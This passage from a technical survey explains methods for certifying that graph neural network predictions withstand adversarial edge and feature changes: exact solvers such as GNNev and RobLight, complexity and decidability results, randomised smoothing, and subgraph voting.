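$$l\,a\le p\le r\,a,\qquad x-r(1-a)\le p\le x-l(1-a).$$

When $a=0$, the first pair of inequalities forces $p=0$, and when $a=1$, the second pair forces $p=x$. These are again the McCormick inequalities, and they are exact here because $a$ is either 0 or 1.

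The ReLU gets a similar treatment. A second binary variable $s$ records whether a hidden unit is on, and the output $h$ for an input $z$ between $l<0$ and $r>0$ must satisfy

$$h\ge 0,\qquad h\ge z,\qquad h\le z-l(1-s),\qquad h\le r\,s.$$

These inequalities describe the ReLU exactly because $s$ must be 0 or 1. If $s$ could take fractional values, they would describe the triangle that Zügner and Günnemann used.

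The result is a mixed-integer linear program whose optimum is the exact worst-case margin. A solver searches over the binary variables by branch-and-bound. Hojny and colleagues stop it once the sign of the margin is clear, either because the lower bound is positive, which proves the prediction robust, or because the solver has found a permitted graph with a negative margin. That graph is a real attack, whereas a negative value in the bilinear program may not correspond to one. If neither happens, the solver runs out of time without settling the sign.

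### Bounds that use the remaining budget

The search time depends heavily on the limits $l$ and $r$, which Hojny and colleagues tighten using the graph and the attacker's budget.

For example, a node might have three neighbours that contribute at least 2, 1 and −1 to its sum. Three other nodes would contribute at least −3, −2 and 1 if the attacker connected them to it. The attacker can make at most two changes.

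| Method | Calculation | Lower limit on the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the budget | −1 − 3 − 2 | −6 |
| Static tightening | current sum 2, then the two worst changes (−3 and −2) | −3 |
| Aggressive tightening, after two decisions | sum 1, then one remaining change (−2) | −1 |

The first method keeps every negative contribution and drops every positive one, which would take four changes. Static tightening starts from the current neighbours and applies only as many changes as the budget allows. It needs one pass through the network before the search begins.

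Aggressive tightening repeats the calculation during the search. In the last row, the solver has already removed the neighbour contributing 1, which uses up one change, and ruled out connecting the node contributing −3, which uses none. The new limit holds only in that branch of the search, so the solver adds it as a local constraint, and only if the current solution violates it.

### What the mixed-integer solver achieved

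Node classification with edge deletions was easy for the solver. The network had two layers of 32 hidden units, and the attacker could delete up to ten edges in total and up to five at any node. The solver determined whether each node in Cora and Citeseer was robust within the 30-minute limit. With the simplest bounds, it took an average of 0.10 seconds per node on Cora and 0.07 seconds on Citeseer. It found 82% of Cora's nodes and 88% of Citeseer's to be robust.

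Those shares are too high by the definition used for the earlier certificates, because Hojny and colleagues tested each node against only one rival class, the next one in the numbering. A node that passes this test may fail against another rival.

Whole-graph classification was much harder. The test data were MUTAG, with 188 molecules of about 18 atoms each, and ENZYMES, with 600 protein graphs of about 33 nodes. The networks had three layers of 16 hidden units, followed by a sum over all nodes, and the attacker could both add and delete edges. The local budget was $\max(0,\,d_v-d_{\max}+s)$, where $d_{\max}$ is the highest degree in the graph. At $s=2$ only the best-connected nodes and those with one edge fewer can change at all. The global budget ranged from 1% to 10% of the edges, which gives ten cases per graph. This table shows the share of ENZYMES cases that each version settled within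 two hours:

| Attack strength | SCIP, simple bounds | SCIP, static tightening | Gurobi, static tightening |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 2 | 94% | 99% | 99.7% |
| s = 3 | 71% | 85% | 94% |
| s = 4 | 51% | 68% | 90% |

Static tightening closes part of the gap between SCIP, an open-source solver, and Gurobi, a commercial one. Aggressive tightening made little further difference on ENZYMES. On MUTAG, it cut the average time from 336 to 238 seconds for cases that proved robust at $s=2$, but only 44 of the 1,589 cases did. For the same 44, solving a linear program for every variable to find the tightest limits this method could give took 6,045 seconds per graph on average and saved about five seconds of search.

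Calling a solver "exact" assumes that it works correctly. Gurobi reported that several of these programs were infeasible, although SCIP had found solutions to them. Gurobi's developers have since fixed the bug, but the team had to leave out every case where the two solvers disagreed.

### Adding one layer at a time

*Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) extended exact verification to two other common ways of combining neighbours, the maximum and the mean. Its tool, GNNev, takes a trained GraphSAGE network, a graph, a set of fragile edges, the two budgets and, optionally, a range for each feature. It returns either a proof of robustness or a counterexample, unless it runs out of time.

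Mean aggregation makes the problem depend on node degrees again. If $d$ is the number of neighbours and $m$ is the mean of their values, then $d\,m$ must equal the sum of those values, and both $d$ and $m$ are unknown once edges can change. GNNev uses Gurobi to handle this product, but first computes bounds on $m$ that respect the budget. For a fixed number of deletions and additions, the mean is lowest when the neighbours kept and added are those with the lowest values, so GNNev only has to compare the possible splits of the budget between deletions and additions.

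In the paper's example, a node has one fixed neighbour with a value between 0 and 1, and two removable neighbours with values between 2 and 3 and between 3 and 5. The attacker can also connect it to two other nodes, with values between −3 and 4 and between −2 and 2. If only one change is allowed, the worst is adding the node with the range −3 to 4, which gives a lower bound on the mean of $(0+2+3-3)/4=0.5$. Ignoring the budget gives a lower bound of −1.67.

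GNNev also avoids encoding the whole network if it can:

1. Compute limits for all hidden values, layer by layer.
2. Encode only the last layer. Its inputs may take any values within their limits.
3. Ask the solver whether the predicted class can lose. If not, the prediction is robust and the work is finished.
4. Otherwise, add the layer before it and ask again. The solver keeps the constraints it has already derived.
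5. If the predicted class can still lose once every layer is in place, the solution is a real attack.

Stopping early is safe because a partial encoding allows everything the full one allows and more. The saving is largest in node classification, where the last layer involves only the target and its neighbours, and each earlier layer involves a wider part of the graph.

Liu and colleagues compared GNNev with the Gurobi version of Hojny and colleagues' tool, SCIP-MPNN, on three-layer networks with 32 hidden units, using sums and deletions only. Each case had 300 seconds on one processor core. GNNev settled all 2,708 nodes of Cora at every budget from 1 to 50 deletions, in 5 to 8 seconds on average against about 14 for SCIP-MPNN. On ENZYMES, the number of graphs settled fell and then rose again:

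| Deletions allowed | Settled by SCIP-MPNN, of 600 | Settled by GNNev, of 600 | Proved robust by GNNev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 572 | 600 | 582 |
| 2 | 491 | 495 | 399 |
| 5 | 35 | 152 | 43 |
| 10 | 20 | 210 | 9 |
| 50 | 20 | 544 | 2 |

The difficult cases for GNNev are those that allow a moderate number of edge deletions, because attacks are rare enough to be hard to find and the permitted graphs are too numerous to exclude quickly. When only one deletion is allowed, GNNev has few graphs to rule out, and when fifty are allowed, almost every prediction has an attack, which it usually finds.

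GNNev also ran on two fraud-detection graphs, Amazon with 11,944 nodes and Yelp with 45,954. The solver handled much smaller problems than these full graphs, because the 1,000 nodes sampled from each had at most 200 nodes within three steps. For edge additions, the fragile set contained one randomly chosen missing edge per node. An attacker who can link any two accounts has far more options, and Liu and colleagues warn that running time grows quickly with the size of the fragile set.

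Some of the attacks it found would be easy to carry out. In the Amazon data, letting the length of the username vary between 1 and 10 characters was enough to change the prediction for 29.1% of the sampled nodes in the network that used mean aggregation. In MUTAG, however, many of the single-edge changes that altered the network's prediction produced molecules that cannot exist, so a failure to certify there may overstate the practical danger.

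### A search built on quick checks

Both tools pass the problem to a general-purpose solver as a long list of inequalities, so the solver doesn't work on the graph itself. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (Lu, Tan and Benedikt, 2025) instead presents RobLight, a tool with its own search procedure. RobLight handles edge additions and deletions in networks that aggregate by sum, max or mean, but it doesn't handle feature changes.

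RobLight marks every fragile edge as unknown and then runs two checks, both of which take polynomial time:

- It sets the unknown edges to their original state and runs the network. If the class has changed, it has found an attack.
- It computes upper and lower limits on all hidden values, whatever the unknown edges turn out to be. If the lower limit for the predicted class is above the upper limit for every rival, no attack exists.

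If neither check gives a definite answer, RobLight picks an unknown edge and splits the problem into two branches. One keeps the edge as it was, and the other flips it, which uses one change from the budget. RobLight then repeats the checks in each branch. Once no edges are unknown or no budget remains, the first check gives a definite answer, so the method is exact.

In the worst case the search visits every combination of edges, but in practice the quick checks rule out most of them. For four-layer networks with sum aggregation on Cora, the search typically took about $2^{0.29(f+1)}$ steps, where $f$ is the number of fragile edges. With 20 fragile edges, that is roughly 70 steps, compared with two million for the full search.

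Much of this efficiency comes from using the structure of the network. RobLight stores all hidden values and recomputes only those that a new decision affects. It picks edges close to the target first, since they influence the result most. It also multiplies by the weight matrix before adding up the neighbours, which gives tighter bounds. Suppose the edge to a neighbour with values (1, 1) is undecided, and the weights are 1 and −1. Multiplying first gives a contribution of zero whether or not the edge is there. Adding first gives each value a separate range from 0 to 1, so the weighted result appears to range from −1 to 1.

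On a set of Cora cases that every version could solve, RobLight took 0.002 seconds on average, compared with 5.1 seconds without any of these improvements. Using the budget to tighten the limits, which had helped SCIP-MPNN a lot on whole graphs, made almost no difference here. The test allowed ten deletions in a graph where the average node has two incoming edges, so the budget rarely restricted which edges could be deleted.

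Lu and colleagues compared the three tools on four-layer networks with 32 hidden units. The attacker could delete 1, 2, 5 or 10 edges, and the time limit was 300 seconds. The table gives the share of cases settled:

| Graph and aggregation | Rival classes tested | RobLight | GNNev | SCIP-MPNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, sum | one | 99.8% | 69% | 82% |
| Cora, sum | all | 99.9% | 75% | not supported |
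| Cora, maximum | all | 99.8% | 65% | not supported |
| Cora, mean | all | 100% | 69% | not supported |
| Citeseer, sum | one | 99.8% | 92% | 98% |
| Citeseer, sum | all | 99.8% | 93% | not supported |

On Cora, with sum aggregation and all rival classes considered, RobLight took 0.22 seconds on average and GNNev took 23, although each average covers only the cases that tool solved. The ranking of the two older tools, GNNev and SCIP-MPNN, evidently depends on the network. GNNev did better with three layers but SCIP-MPNN did better with four, even though Lu and colleagues ran it with the slower SCIP solver because of the Gurobi bug.

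RobLight's advantage was even larger when classifying whole graphs, where the attacker could make up to five changes, either deleting edges or adding them between any two nodes. Given 600 seconds per case, RobLight settled all 1,128 MUTAG cases, while SCIP-MPNN settled 478. On ENZYMES, with one rival class, RobLight settled 94% of cases and SCIP-MPNN settled 19%.

RobLight is fast enough to compute a robustness radius, the largest number of changes that a prediction survives. For the four-layer network with sum aggregation on Cora, 580 of the 2,708 nodes had a radius of zero, meaning that a single deletion can change the prediction. Another 1,447 kept their class whatever the attacker deleted, and the search ran out of time on 17. The graph is directed, so any node with no incoming edges counts as robust because the attacker has nothing to delete. The share of robust predictions therefore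 depends on the graph's structure as well as the quality of the network.

General-purpose solvers still have one advantage over RobLight, which is that they can write out a proof for a separate, simpler program to check. Liu and colleagues point out that RobLight cannot do this, so anyone who relies on its results has to trust its code.

None of the three tools can handle networks close to the size of a large modern one. Lu and colleagues knew of no exact results for networks larger than four layers of 32 hidden units.

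### Bounds for networks that rescale by degree

The exact tools do not cover the GCN's symmetric rescaling. For GCNs, the alternative is to compute a lower bound that holds for all permitted graphs at once, as Zügner and Günnemann did.

Jin, Shi and colleagues published the first such certificate for whole-graph classification in 2020, with local and global budgets on edge changes. It relies on Lagrangian dualisation, which replaces a difficult constraint with a penalty for violating it. One such constraint in an undirected graph is that an edge deleted at one end must also be deleted at the other.

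Suppose the margin is 0.3 and the attacker can delete one edge. The deletion lowers the margin by 0.5 through one endpoint and raises it by 0.4 through the other, so the true result is 0.2. If the attacker could choose separately at each endpoint, it would delete the edge only at the first, and the bound would be −0.2. The bound can be tightened by adding 0.4 to the margin if the edge is deleted at the first endpoint and subtracting 0.4 if it is deleted at the second. These terms cancel when the edge is deleted at both, so the bound stays valid. The attacker can now lower the margin by at most 0.1 at the first endpoint and not at all at the second, which gives the correct 0.2.

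Once the Lagrange multipliers are fixed, the nodes depend on one another less directly, and dynamic programming can divide the budget among them. Jin and colleagues use convex envelopes for the nonlinear parts of the network. The bound is quick to compute, and training with it increased the number of graphs they could certify. However, it is only a lower bound and covers only edge changes.

*Formal Verification of Graph Convolutional Networks with Uncertain Node Features and Uncertain Graph Structure* (Ladner, Eichelbeck and Althoff, 2025) allows changes to both node features and graph structure in networks with several message-passing steps. The method passes a set of inputs through the network to compute a set that contains every possible output, rather than searching for the worst graph. If the predicted class has the highest score everywhere in that output set, the prediction is robust.

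The sets are polynomial zonotopes. An ordinary zonotope is a centre plus fixed directions, each multiplied by a factor between −1 and 1. A polynomial zonotope also allows products and powers of these factors. This suits graph networks, where the same uncertain edge affects both the weight a node gives to its neighbour and the neighbour's hidden value.

To see the benefit, let an uncertain edge have strength $a=(1+\alpha)/2$, with $\alpha$ between −1 and 1. Suppose the margin is $0.6+xh$, where the weight is $x=a$ and the hidden value is $h=2a-1=\alpha$. Separate ranges for $x$ and $h$ allow the product to fall to −1, and the bound on the margin is −0.4. Keeping the common factor gives

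$$xh=\tfrac12\alpha+\tfrac12\alpha^2 .$$

The first term is at least −0.5 and the second is never negative, so the margin is at least 0.1 and the prediction is certified. The true worst-case margin is 0.6, which occurs when the edge is absent.

The method must approximate functions that are not polynomials, such as the ReLU and the inverse square root of the degree, and allow for the approximation error. These errors add up from layer to layer, so Liu and colleagues class the method as approximate. But it handles symmetric rescaling, uncertain features and uncertain edges in one calculation, which no exact tool does.

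### Which questions have an algorithm at all

All the methods so far start from a particular graph. One might instead want a guarantee about every graph, for example that a fraud detector never clears an account with certain features. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks*, proved that no algorithm can decide in general whether such a guarantee holds for a whole-graph classifier. The result applies if the graphs can be any size and the conditions on degrees and features are not too restrictive.

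Their proof uses Post's correspondence problem, in which each domino has a word on its top half and another on its bottom half. The task is to decide whether some row of dominoes, with repeats allowed, spells the same word along the top and the bottom. For example, placing *a* over *ab* next to *ba* over *a* gives *aba* in both rows. No algorithm solves this problem for every set of dominoes, because nobody can say in advance how long a row to try. Sälzer and Lange construct a network that gives a particular output exactly when its input graph represents a solution. An algorithm that could decide whether some graph produces this output would therefore solve Post's problem.

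They also proved that the question is decidable for node classifiers when node degree is bounded. A two-layer network's prediction for a node depends only on nodes within two steps of it. If no node has more than three neighbours, there are at most ten such nodes, including the node itself, and they can form only finitely many patterns. For each pattern, the unknown features are subject to linear constraints and the ReLUs divide the network into finitely many linear pieces, so a computer can check every case.

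Edge certificates are easier still. With one starting graph and a finite budget, there are finitely many permitted graphs, so running the network on each would answer the question. If features can also vary within ranges, there are infinitely many inputs but still finitely many graphs, so the result for limited degrees applies.

A problem can be decidable and still take a long time to solve. Lu and colleagues show that deciding whether an attack exists is NP-complete even for one fixed two-layer network, by a reduction from the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the given positive integers add up to a target number. For example, if the integers are 3, 5 and 8 and the target is 11, the reduction gives a node four neighbours with the features 3, 5, 8 and −11, and the attacker may delete up to three of the four edges. The network gives class 1 a constant score of ½ and class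 2 the absolute value of the sum $z$ of the neighbours' features, computed as $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$. The sum is originally 5, so class 2 wins. Deleting the edge to the neighbour with the feature 5 makes the sum zero, because 3 + 8 = 11, and class 1 wins. The limit of three deletions stops the attacker from removing all four neighbours, which would also make the sum zero.

*Degree-bounded Satisfiability of Local MPNNs with Sum Aggregation is NEXPTIME-hard* (Sälzer, November 2026) settled the exact difficulty of the question about all graphs of limited degree, using a proof idea from the AI model GPT-6 Astra. The problem is NEXP-complete, even if no node may have more than three neighbours. NEXP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. It is provably larger than NP, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists for this problem, whether or not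 P equals NP.

Sälzer's construction shows that the difficulty arises because a small network can recognise a correct computation of exponential length. A computation of $2^h$ steps is too long for the network to examine directly, but a binary tree of height $h$ can represent it. The root stores the first and last states of the computation, its two children do the same for the first and second halves, and so on down to single steps at the leaves. Each state includes the computer's entire memory, encoded in the digits of a few rational numbers. Each node checks only that its children's halves fit together, and $h$ rounds of message passing carry any error to the root.

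Small changes to the network or the permitted graphs alter the difficulty a great deal, as the results that Sälzer collects show. The question in each row is whether any permitted input produces a given output:

| Permitted graphs | Network | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One graph with a finite edge budget | sums or means over neighbours | NP-complete |
| Any graph with at most three neighbours per node, any rational features | sums over neighbours | NEXP-complete |
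| Any graph, features from a finite list | sums over neighbours, hidden values capped at 1 | PSPACE-complete |
| Any graph, features from a finite list | sums over neighbours, ordinary ReLU | undecidable |
| Any graph, features from a finite list | sums over neighbours and over the whole graph in one layer | undecidable |

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory. The third and fourth rows differ only in whether hidden values can grow without limit.

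These results assume exact arithmetic, but real networks compute with a fixed number of digits. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (2025) proves that limited precision makes verification decidable even for networks that sum over the whole graph. The problem is then NEXP-complete if the task is to find a bad input, and coNEXP-complete if the task is to rule one out.

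## Guarantees from random sampling and from voting

The certificates described so far are white-box. They use the network's formula and weights, so each new type of network needs its own derivation. A black-box certificate uses only the network's predictions, so it applies to any type of network. It runs the network on many altered copies of the graph and takes a vote among the predictions. If the winning class has a large enough lead, a few edge changes cannot overturn it.

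### Randomised smoothing step by step

Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, were the first to apply randomised smoothing, a method from image classification, to graph neural networks. It works as follows for a single node:

1. Make a noisy copy of the graph. Delete each edge with probability $p_-$ and add each missing edge with probability $p_+$, independently of the others.
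2. Run the network on the copy and record the class it predicts.
3. Repeat this many times. The most frequent class is the final prediction.
4. From the votes, compute a lower limit on the share this class would get if the sampling went on forever.
5. Find the largest number of edge changes that provably leaves the class ahead.

Step 5 is easiest to follow if the noise only deletes edges. Let $p_-=0.5$ and $p_+=0$, and suppose the classifier predicts class A for 95% of noisy copies of the original graph. An attacker then deletes one edge. Half of those noisy copies lack that edge, and they follow the same distribution as noisy copies of the attacked graph. In the worst case, this half contains all the copies given another class, which are 5% of the total and so 10% of the half. Class A therefore gets at least 90% of the votes on the attacked graph.

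If the attacker deletes two edges, only a quarter of the original noisy copies have lost both, so the other classes could have up to 20% of the votes. With three deletions the figure is 40%, and with four it is 80%. The vote therefore certifies three deletions. In general, if class A has a share $p$ on the original graph, its share after $r$ deletions is at least

$$1-\frac{1-p}{p_-^{\,r}}.$$

Added edges are harder to certify. A noisy copy of the attacked graph loses all $r$ added edges with probability $p_-^{\,r}$, and it looks like a noisy copy of the original only when this happens. The network could give any answer on the other copies, so class A is guaranteed only a fraction $p\,p_-^{\,r}$ of the votes. In the example, this is 47.5% for a single addition, which is not a majority. Raising $p_-$ to 0.8 helps, but even a unanimous vote then certifies at most three additions, because $0.8^3=0.512$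 and $0.8^4=0.41$.

Noise that also adds edges removes this limit. The calculation groups the noisy graphs by how many of the attacker's node pairs the noise has flipped, which gives $a+d+1$ groups for $a$ additions and $d$ deletions. Within a group, every graph has the same ratio between its probability of coming from the original graph and its probability of coming from the attacked graph. The worst possible network votes for A in the groups where this ratio is largest, because the attack reduces the probability of those graphs by the largest factor.

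The number of groups does not depend on the size of the graph, whereas an earlier method needed up to about $n^4$ groups for a graph with $n$ nodes. On ImageNet photographs, Bojchevski and colleagues cut the time for this step from four days to 2.5 milliseconds.

### A guarantee with a stated probability

There are too many possible noisy graphs to run the network on all of them, so the true vote share has to be estimated from a sample. If 95 of 100 noisy copies give class A, the standard upper confidence limit on the other classes' share of the vote is 12.6%, at 99% confidence. That is low enough to certify one deletion. If 9,500 of 10,000 copies give A, the limit falls to 5.5%, which is low enough to certify three. Bojchevski and colleagues used 1,000 samples to choose the class and another million to estimate its share.

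The 99% confidence refers to the sampling, which overestimates the share of class A in at most 1% of repetitions. Someone who certifies 1,000 nodes this way should expect up to ten overestimates, although an overestimate does not mean that a successful attack exists.

The guarantee applies to the majority vote, not to the original network. In the example, the network might change its answer on the actual graph after a single deletion, and the proof would still hold. A defender who wants the guarantee must therefore use the vote for every prediction and accept its running time and accuracy. Training the network on noisy graphs helps, because the network then classifies the noisy copies more consistently.

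The method is also less precise because it ignores how the network works. In *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2020) proved that when the noise flips every pair with the same probability, no one can certify more changes from the vote shares alone, because for some network with the same shares, the predicted class would lose or tie the vote if the attacker made one more change. The actual network may be much more robust than that one.

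### Why graphs need two noise levels

Earlier smoothing methods for binary data flipped every entry with the same probability. Most pairs of nodes in a real graph are unconnected, so this adds far more edges than it deletes. The part of Cora-ML that Bojchevski and colleagues used has 2,810 nodes and 7,981 edges. Flipping 1% of all pairs deletes about 80 edges and adds about 39,000 false ones. The average node, which has six neighbours, gains 28 random ones.

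Even this much noise gives very weak guarantees. The noise reproduces a given edge change in only 1% of the copies, so class A needs about 99.5% of the votes for a certificate against one change. Stronger noise would lower that requirement but make the real links even harder to distinguish from the false ones.

Using separate probabilities for adding and deleting links solves this problem. In one experiment, Bojchevski and colleagues deleted each link with probability 0.4 and added each missing link with probability 0.00002. On Cora-ML, this deletes about 3,200 links and adds only about 80.

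They measured the benefit on node features, which are also mostly zeros. With 10% uniform flipping, the certificate covered an average of 2.03 feature changes. With probabilities of 0.6 for deletions and 0.01 for additions, it covered 9.99 deletions or 3.38 additions. They report an even larger benefit for edges.

Edge additions remained the hardest changes to certify, because a few new neighbours from another class can outnumber a node's original ones. Using noise that only deletes edges certified many more nodes against deletions. As with the bilinear certificate, a guarantee against deletions also covers the case where an attacker has already added edges to the observed graph.

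Of the three networks tested, APPNP was the most robust to edge changes, ahead of the GCN and GAT, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. GAT was the most robust to feature changes. Bojchevski and colleagues concluded that none of the three was really robust, especially to edge changes.

### An early result: 15 changed edges on Cora

Wang and colleagues used uniform flipping, but they applied it only to the pairs that include the target node. For a GCN on Cora, with 50,000 samples and 99.9% confidence, they reported these shares of nodes that were both correctly classified and certified:

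| Edge changes allowed | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 0.49 |

This was a striking result in 2020, but it applies only to attacks that change the target's own edges, not to attacks through other nodes. The test covered 100 nodes, so the margin of error is about ten percentage points.

The noise also hid the target's real neighbours among false ones. It flipped each pair with probability 0.3, so a typical target kept about three of its four real neighbours and gained about 810 false ones. An attacker with 15 changes can replace all the neighbours of an average node, so a classifier that withstands that many changes cannot depend much on those neighbours. At a flip probability of 0.5, the noisy edges contain no information, and Wang and colleagues found that certified accuracy no longer depended on the number of changes.

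Their results on the MUTAG molecules are harder to defend. Certified accuracy was 0.45 for five or ten edge changes and 0.40 for 15. MUTAG has only two classes, so a classifier that always predicted the more common one would be right for at least half of the molecules, and no edge change could alter its predictions.

### Voting without random noise

Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *GNNCert*, replaced the random copies with a fixed division of the graph. Their method classifies whole graphs:

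1. Assign every pair of nodes to one of $T$ groups. A hash function, a fixed formula that scatters its inputs evenly, computes the group number from the two nodes' identifiers.
2. Build $T$ subgraphs. Each contains all the nodes, but only the edges in one group.
3. Run the network on each subgraph and count the votes.

An edge's group depends only on its endpoints, so adding or deleting an edge affects one subgraph and at most one vote. If that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, the lead shrinks by two votes.

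Suppose 30 subgraphs give 21 votes to class A and 9 to class B. After five changes, A still wins by at least 16 to 14. A sixth change can produce a tie, which goes to the class with the lower number. If the winner has $N_A$ votes and the runner-up $N_B$, the certified number of changes is therefore

$$M=\left\lfloor\frac{N_A-N_B-[A>B]}{2}\right\rfloor,$$

where the bracket is 1 if A has the higher class number and 0 otherwise. Li and Wang (2025), in *AGNNCert*, give this condition. The formula printed in *GNNCert* allows one change too many if the lead is even and the runner-up has the lower number.

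The method counts every vote, so there is no sampling error and the guarantee is certain. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the hash function and the network's weights. Xia and colleagues proved that their bound is the best possible without information about the network.

Li and Wang extended the method to node classification and to attackers who create new nodes. With the division above, a fake account with 50 links could affect 50 votes. They therefore treat each link as two directed edges and put all of a node's outgoing edges in the same subgraph. A node can then influence others in only one subgraph, so a fake account can change at most one vote, however many links it has.

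For attacks that change both edges and features on the PROTEINS graphs, this version certified up to 15 changes, compared with 7 for *GNNCert*. *GNNCert* has to divide the features as well as the edges to cover both kinds of change, which leaves each subgraph with much less information.

### How much of the graph the votes use

Li and Wang report about 70% certified accuracy for node classification with 200 arbitrary changes. Each change can reduce the lead by two votes, so this requires at least 400 subgraphs. The average node in Cora-ML has 5.6 neighbours, so it has edges in at most about six subgraphs. It is isolated in all the others, where a message-passing network classifies it from its own features and gives the same answer every time.

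Those identical votes decide the result for every node with fewer than 200 neighbours, so for these nodes the certificate proves the robustness of a classifier that in effect ignores the graph.

The same applies to the typical node in all three citation graphs at both of the paper's default settings, 30 and 300 subgraphs. This table compares the ordinary GCN with the version of the vote that divides edges into groups. Amazon-C is a graph of products.

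| Graph | Average neighbours | Accuracy, GCN | Accuracy, vote | Test time, GCN | Test time, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 5.6 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.01 s | 7.35 s |
| Citeseer | 2.8 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.01 s | 8.36 s |
| PubMed | 4.5 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.02 s | 44.91 s |
| Amazon-C | 71.5 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.08 s | 35.29 s |

The small loss of accuracy on the citation graphs mainly shows how well the features work by themselves. The GCN in this comparison is also weak, since Klicpera and colleagues' tuned GCN reached 83.4% on Cora-ML. The loss would probably be larger against a better network.

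Voting makes more use of the edges when nodes have many neighbours and there are few subgraphs. Li and Wang also tested a graph of 2.4 million Amazon products, where the average node has about 50 neighbours. With 80 subgraphs, such a node has an edge in about 38 of them. Accuracy fell from 0.72 to 0.68, and test time rose from 1.1 to 107 seconds.

Using more subgraphs allows more changes to be certified but leaves fewer edges in each subgraph. *AuditVotes* (2025) describes the same trade-off and tries to improve it for both random sampling and fixed divisions. Voting can also protect against tampered training data. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) certifies up to 25 changes for node classification, with accuracy on Cora-ML falling from 0.73 to 0.68. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* covers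 changed labels as well as edges.

### Black-box and white-box certificates compared

| Certificate | Networks covered | Limits on the attacker | Guarantee | Main computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PageRank, local budgets | π-PPNP and its relatives | per node | exact | 42 policy-iteration runs for all of Cora-ML |
| PageRank, global budget | π-PPNP and its relatives | per node and total | lower bound | one linear program per node and rival class |
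| Bilinear program | two-layer GCN, deletions only | per node and total | lower bound | up to hundreds of linear programs per node |
| Exact verifiers | small networks using sums, means or maxima | per node and total | exact | a search that can take exponential time |
| Randomised smoothing | any, but certifies the vote | total | lower bound, with stated probability | up to a million network runs, shared by all nodes |
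| Voting on subgraphs | any message-passing network, but certifies the vote | total | lower bound, certain | one network run per subgraph, shared by all nodes |

Smoothing is faster than the number of samples suggests, because each run classifies every node. Bojchevski and colleagues certified all the test nodes of Cora-ML in under 25 minutes, or 0.54 seconds per node. Fixed divisions need far fewer runs. On Cora-ML, Li and Wang's method took about 7 seconds, while a sampling certificate against fake nodes took 1,658. The version of their method with directed edges also certified many more nodes than the sampling certificate when each fake node could have five links.

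The shares of nodes that two methods certify are comparable only if the attacker has the same options in both. Bojchevski and colleagues compared smoothing with the PageRank certificate for edge deletions on Cora-ML, using 50 random nodes. They set the PageRank certificate's local budgets equal to its global budget, so that only the total number of deletions mattered. Smoothing certified significantly more nodes, and its advantage grew with the number of deletions. The PageRank attacker could not delete the edges of a spanning tree, and each of its deletions removed a link in only one direction. Both restrictions favoured the PageRank certificate, which makes smoothing's advantage more convincing.

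Even so, the comparison does not show that the PageRank bound is looser, because the certificates covered different classifiers. The PageRank certificate covered the original PPNP-type network, and the other covered its smoothed version, which may be more robust. The test also used only a global budget, the setting where the PageRank method is weakest. Bojchevski and colleagues left out edge additions because the PageRank method took more than 12 hours on them.

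With local budgets, the advantage shifts to the PageRank certificate. It can handle one change at every node of Cora-ML, but the black-box methods use only the total number of changes, so they would need to certify against all 2,995 together.

A failed black-box certificate is also less informative than a failed exact one, which provides an attack. If the majority is narrow, the defender knows only that some network with the same votes could be vulnerable, not whether the network in use is.

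Black-box certificates also depend on the graph the defender observes. Akhondzadeh and colleagues used their EvA attack to reduce the number of nodes that smoothing could certify against three edge deletions on Cora-ML. Changing 5% of the edges pushed certified accuracy below that of a network that ignores edges. The smoothed classifier's ordinary accuracy stayed the same, so a check on labelled nodes would not have revealed the attack.

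## Undirected edges, shared attacks, unequal costs and tampered training data

The PageRank certificates assume that an attacker can change one direction of a link without changing the other. Like most of the other certificates, they also assess each node separately, count every edit equally and treat the trained weights as fixed. Real attackers may not fit these assumptions, and dropping an assumption can make a certificate too pessimistic, harder to compute or invalid.

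### Links that run both ways

An undirected link between nodes $i$ and $j$ consists of two directed edges, $i\to j$ and $j\to i$, so editing the link changes both. Bojchevski and Günnemann define their fragile edges and budgets for directed graphs, so policy iteration can change one direction without the other.

Positive certificates from the directed problem remain valid for undirected graphs if the budgets are converted correctly. If the attacker can change at most $b_v$ links at node $v$, the local budget stays $b_v$, because each change alters exactly one edge leaving $v$. A global budget of $B$ links becomes $2B$, because each link corresponds to two directed edges. If the fragile set also contains both directions of every fragile link, every permitted undirected graph is a permitted directed graph. The directed problem then minimises the margin over a larger set, so its result is a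 lower bound on the undirected worst-case margin.

Forgetting to double the global budget can produce a false certificate. Take a triangle with $\alpha=0.5$ and $h=(0.65,\,0.65,\,-1.35)$, where the attacker controls only the link between nodes 1 and 2. Node 1's margin is 0.01 after deleting only $1\to2$, 0.17 after deleting only $2\to1$, and −0.017 after deleting both. An exact certificate with a directed budget of one would certify node 1 as robust, although removing a single undirected link changes its prediction.

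Attacks do not carry over in the same way. Suppose a graph consists of two separate links, 1–2 and 3–4, with $\alpha=0.5$ and $h=(0.5,\,0.5,\,-1.5,\,-1.5)$, and the attacker can connect nodes 1 and 3:

| Change | Margin of node 1 |
|---|---|
| none | 0.5 |
| add 1→3 only | −0.071 |
| add the link in both directions | 0.056 |

Policy iteration adds $1\to3$ but not $3\to1$, because the second edge would let the walker return to nodes that favour the predicted class. It therefore reports an attack that is impossible on an undirected graph, where node 1 is robust. The certificate with local budgets is exact for directed edits but gives only a lower bound for undirected ones. To check whether an attack works on the undirected graph, one can make each edit in both directions, check the budgets again and rerun the classifier.

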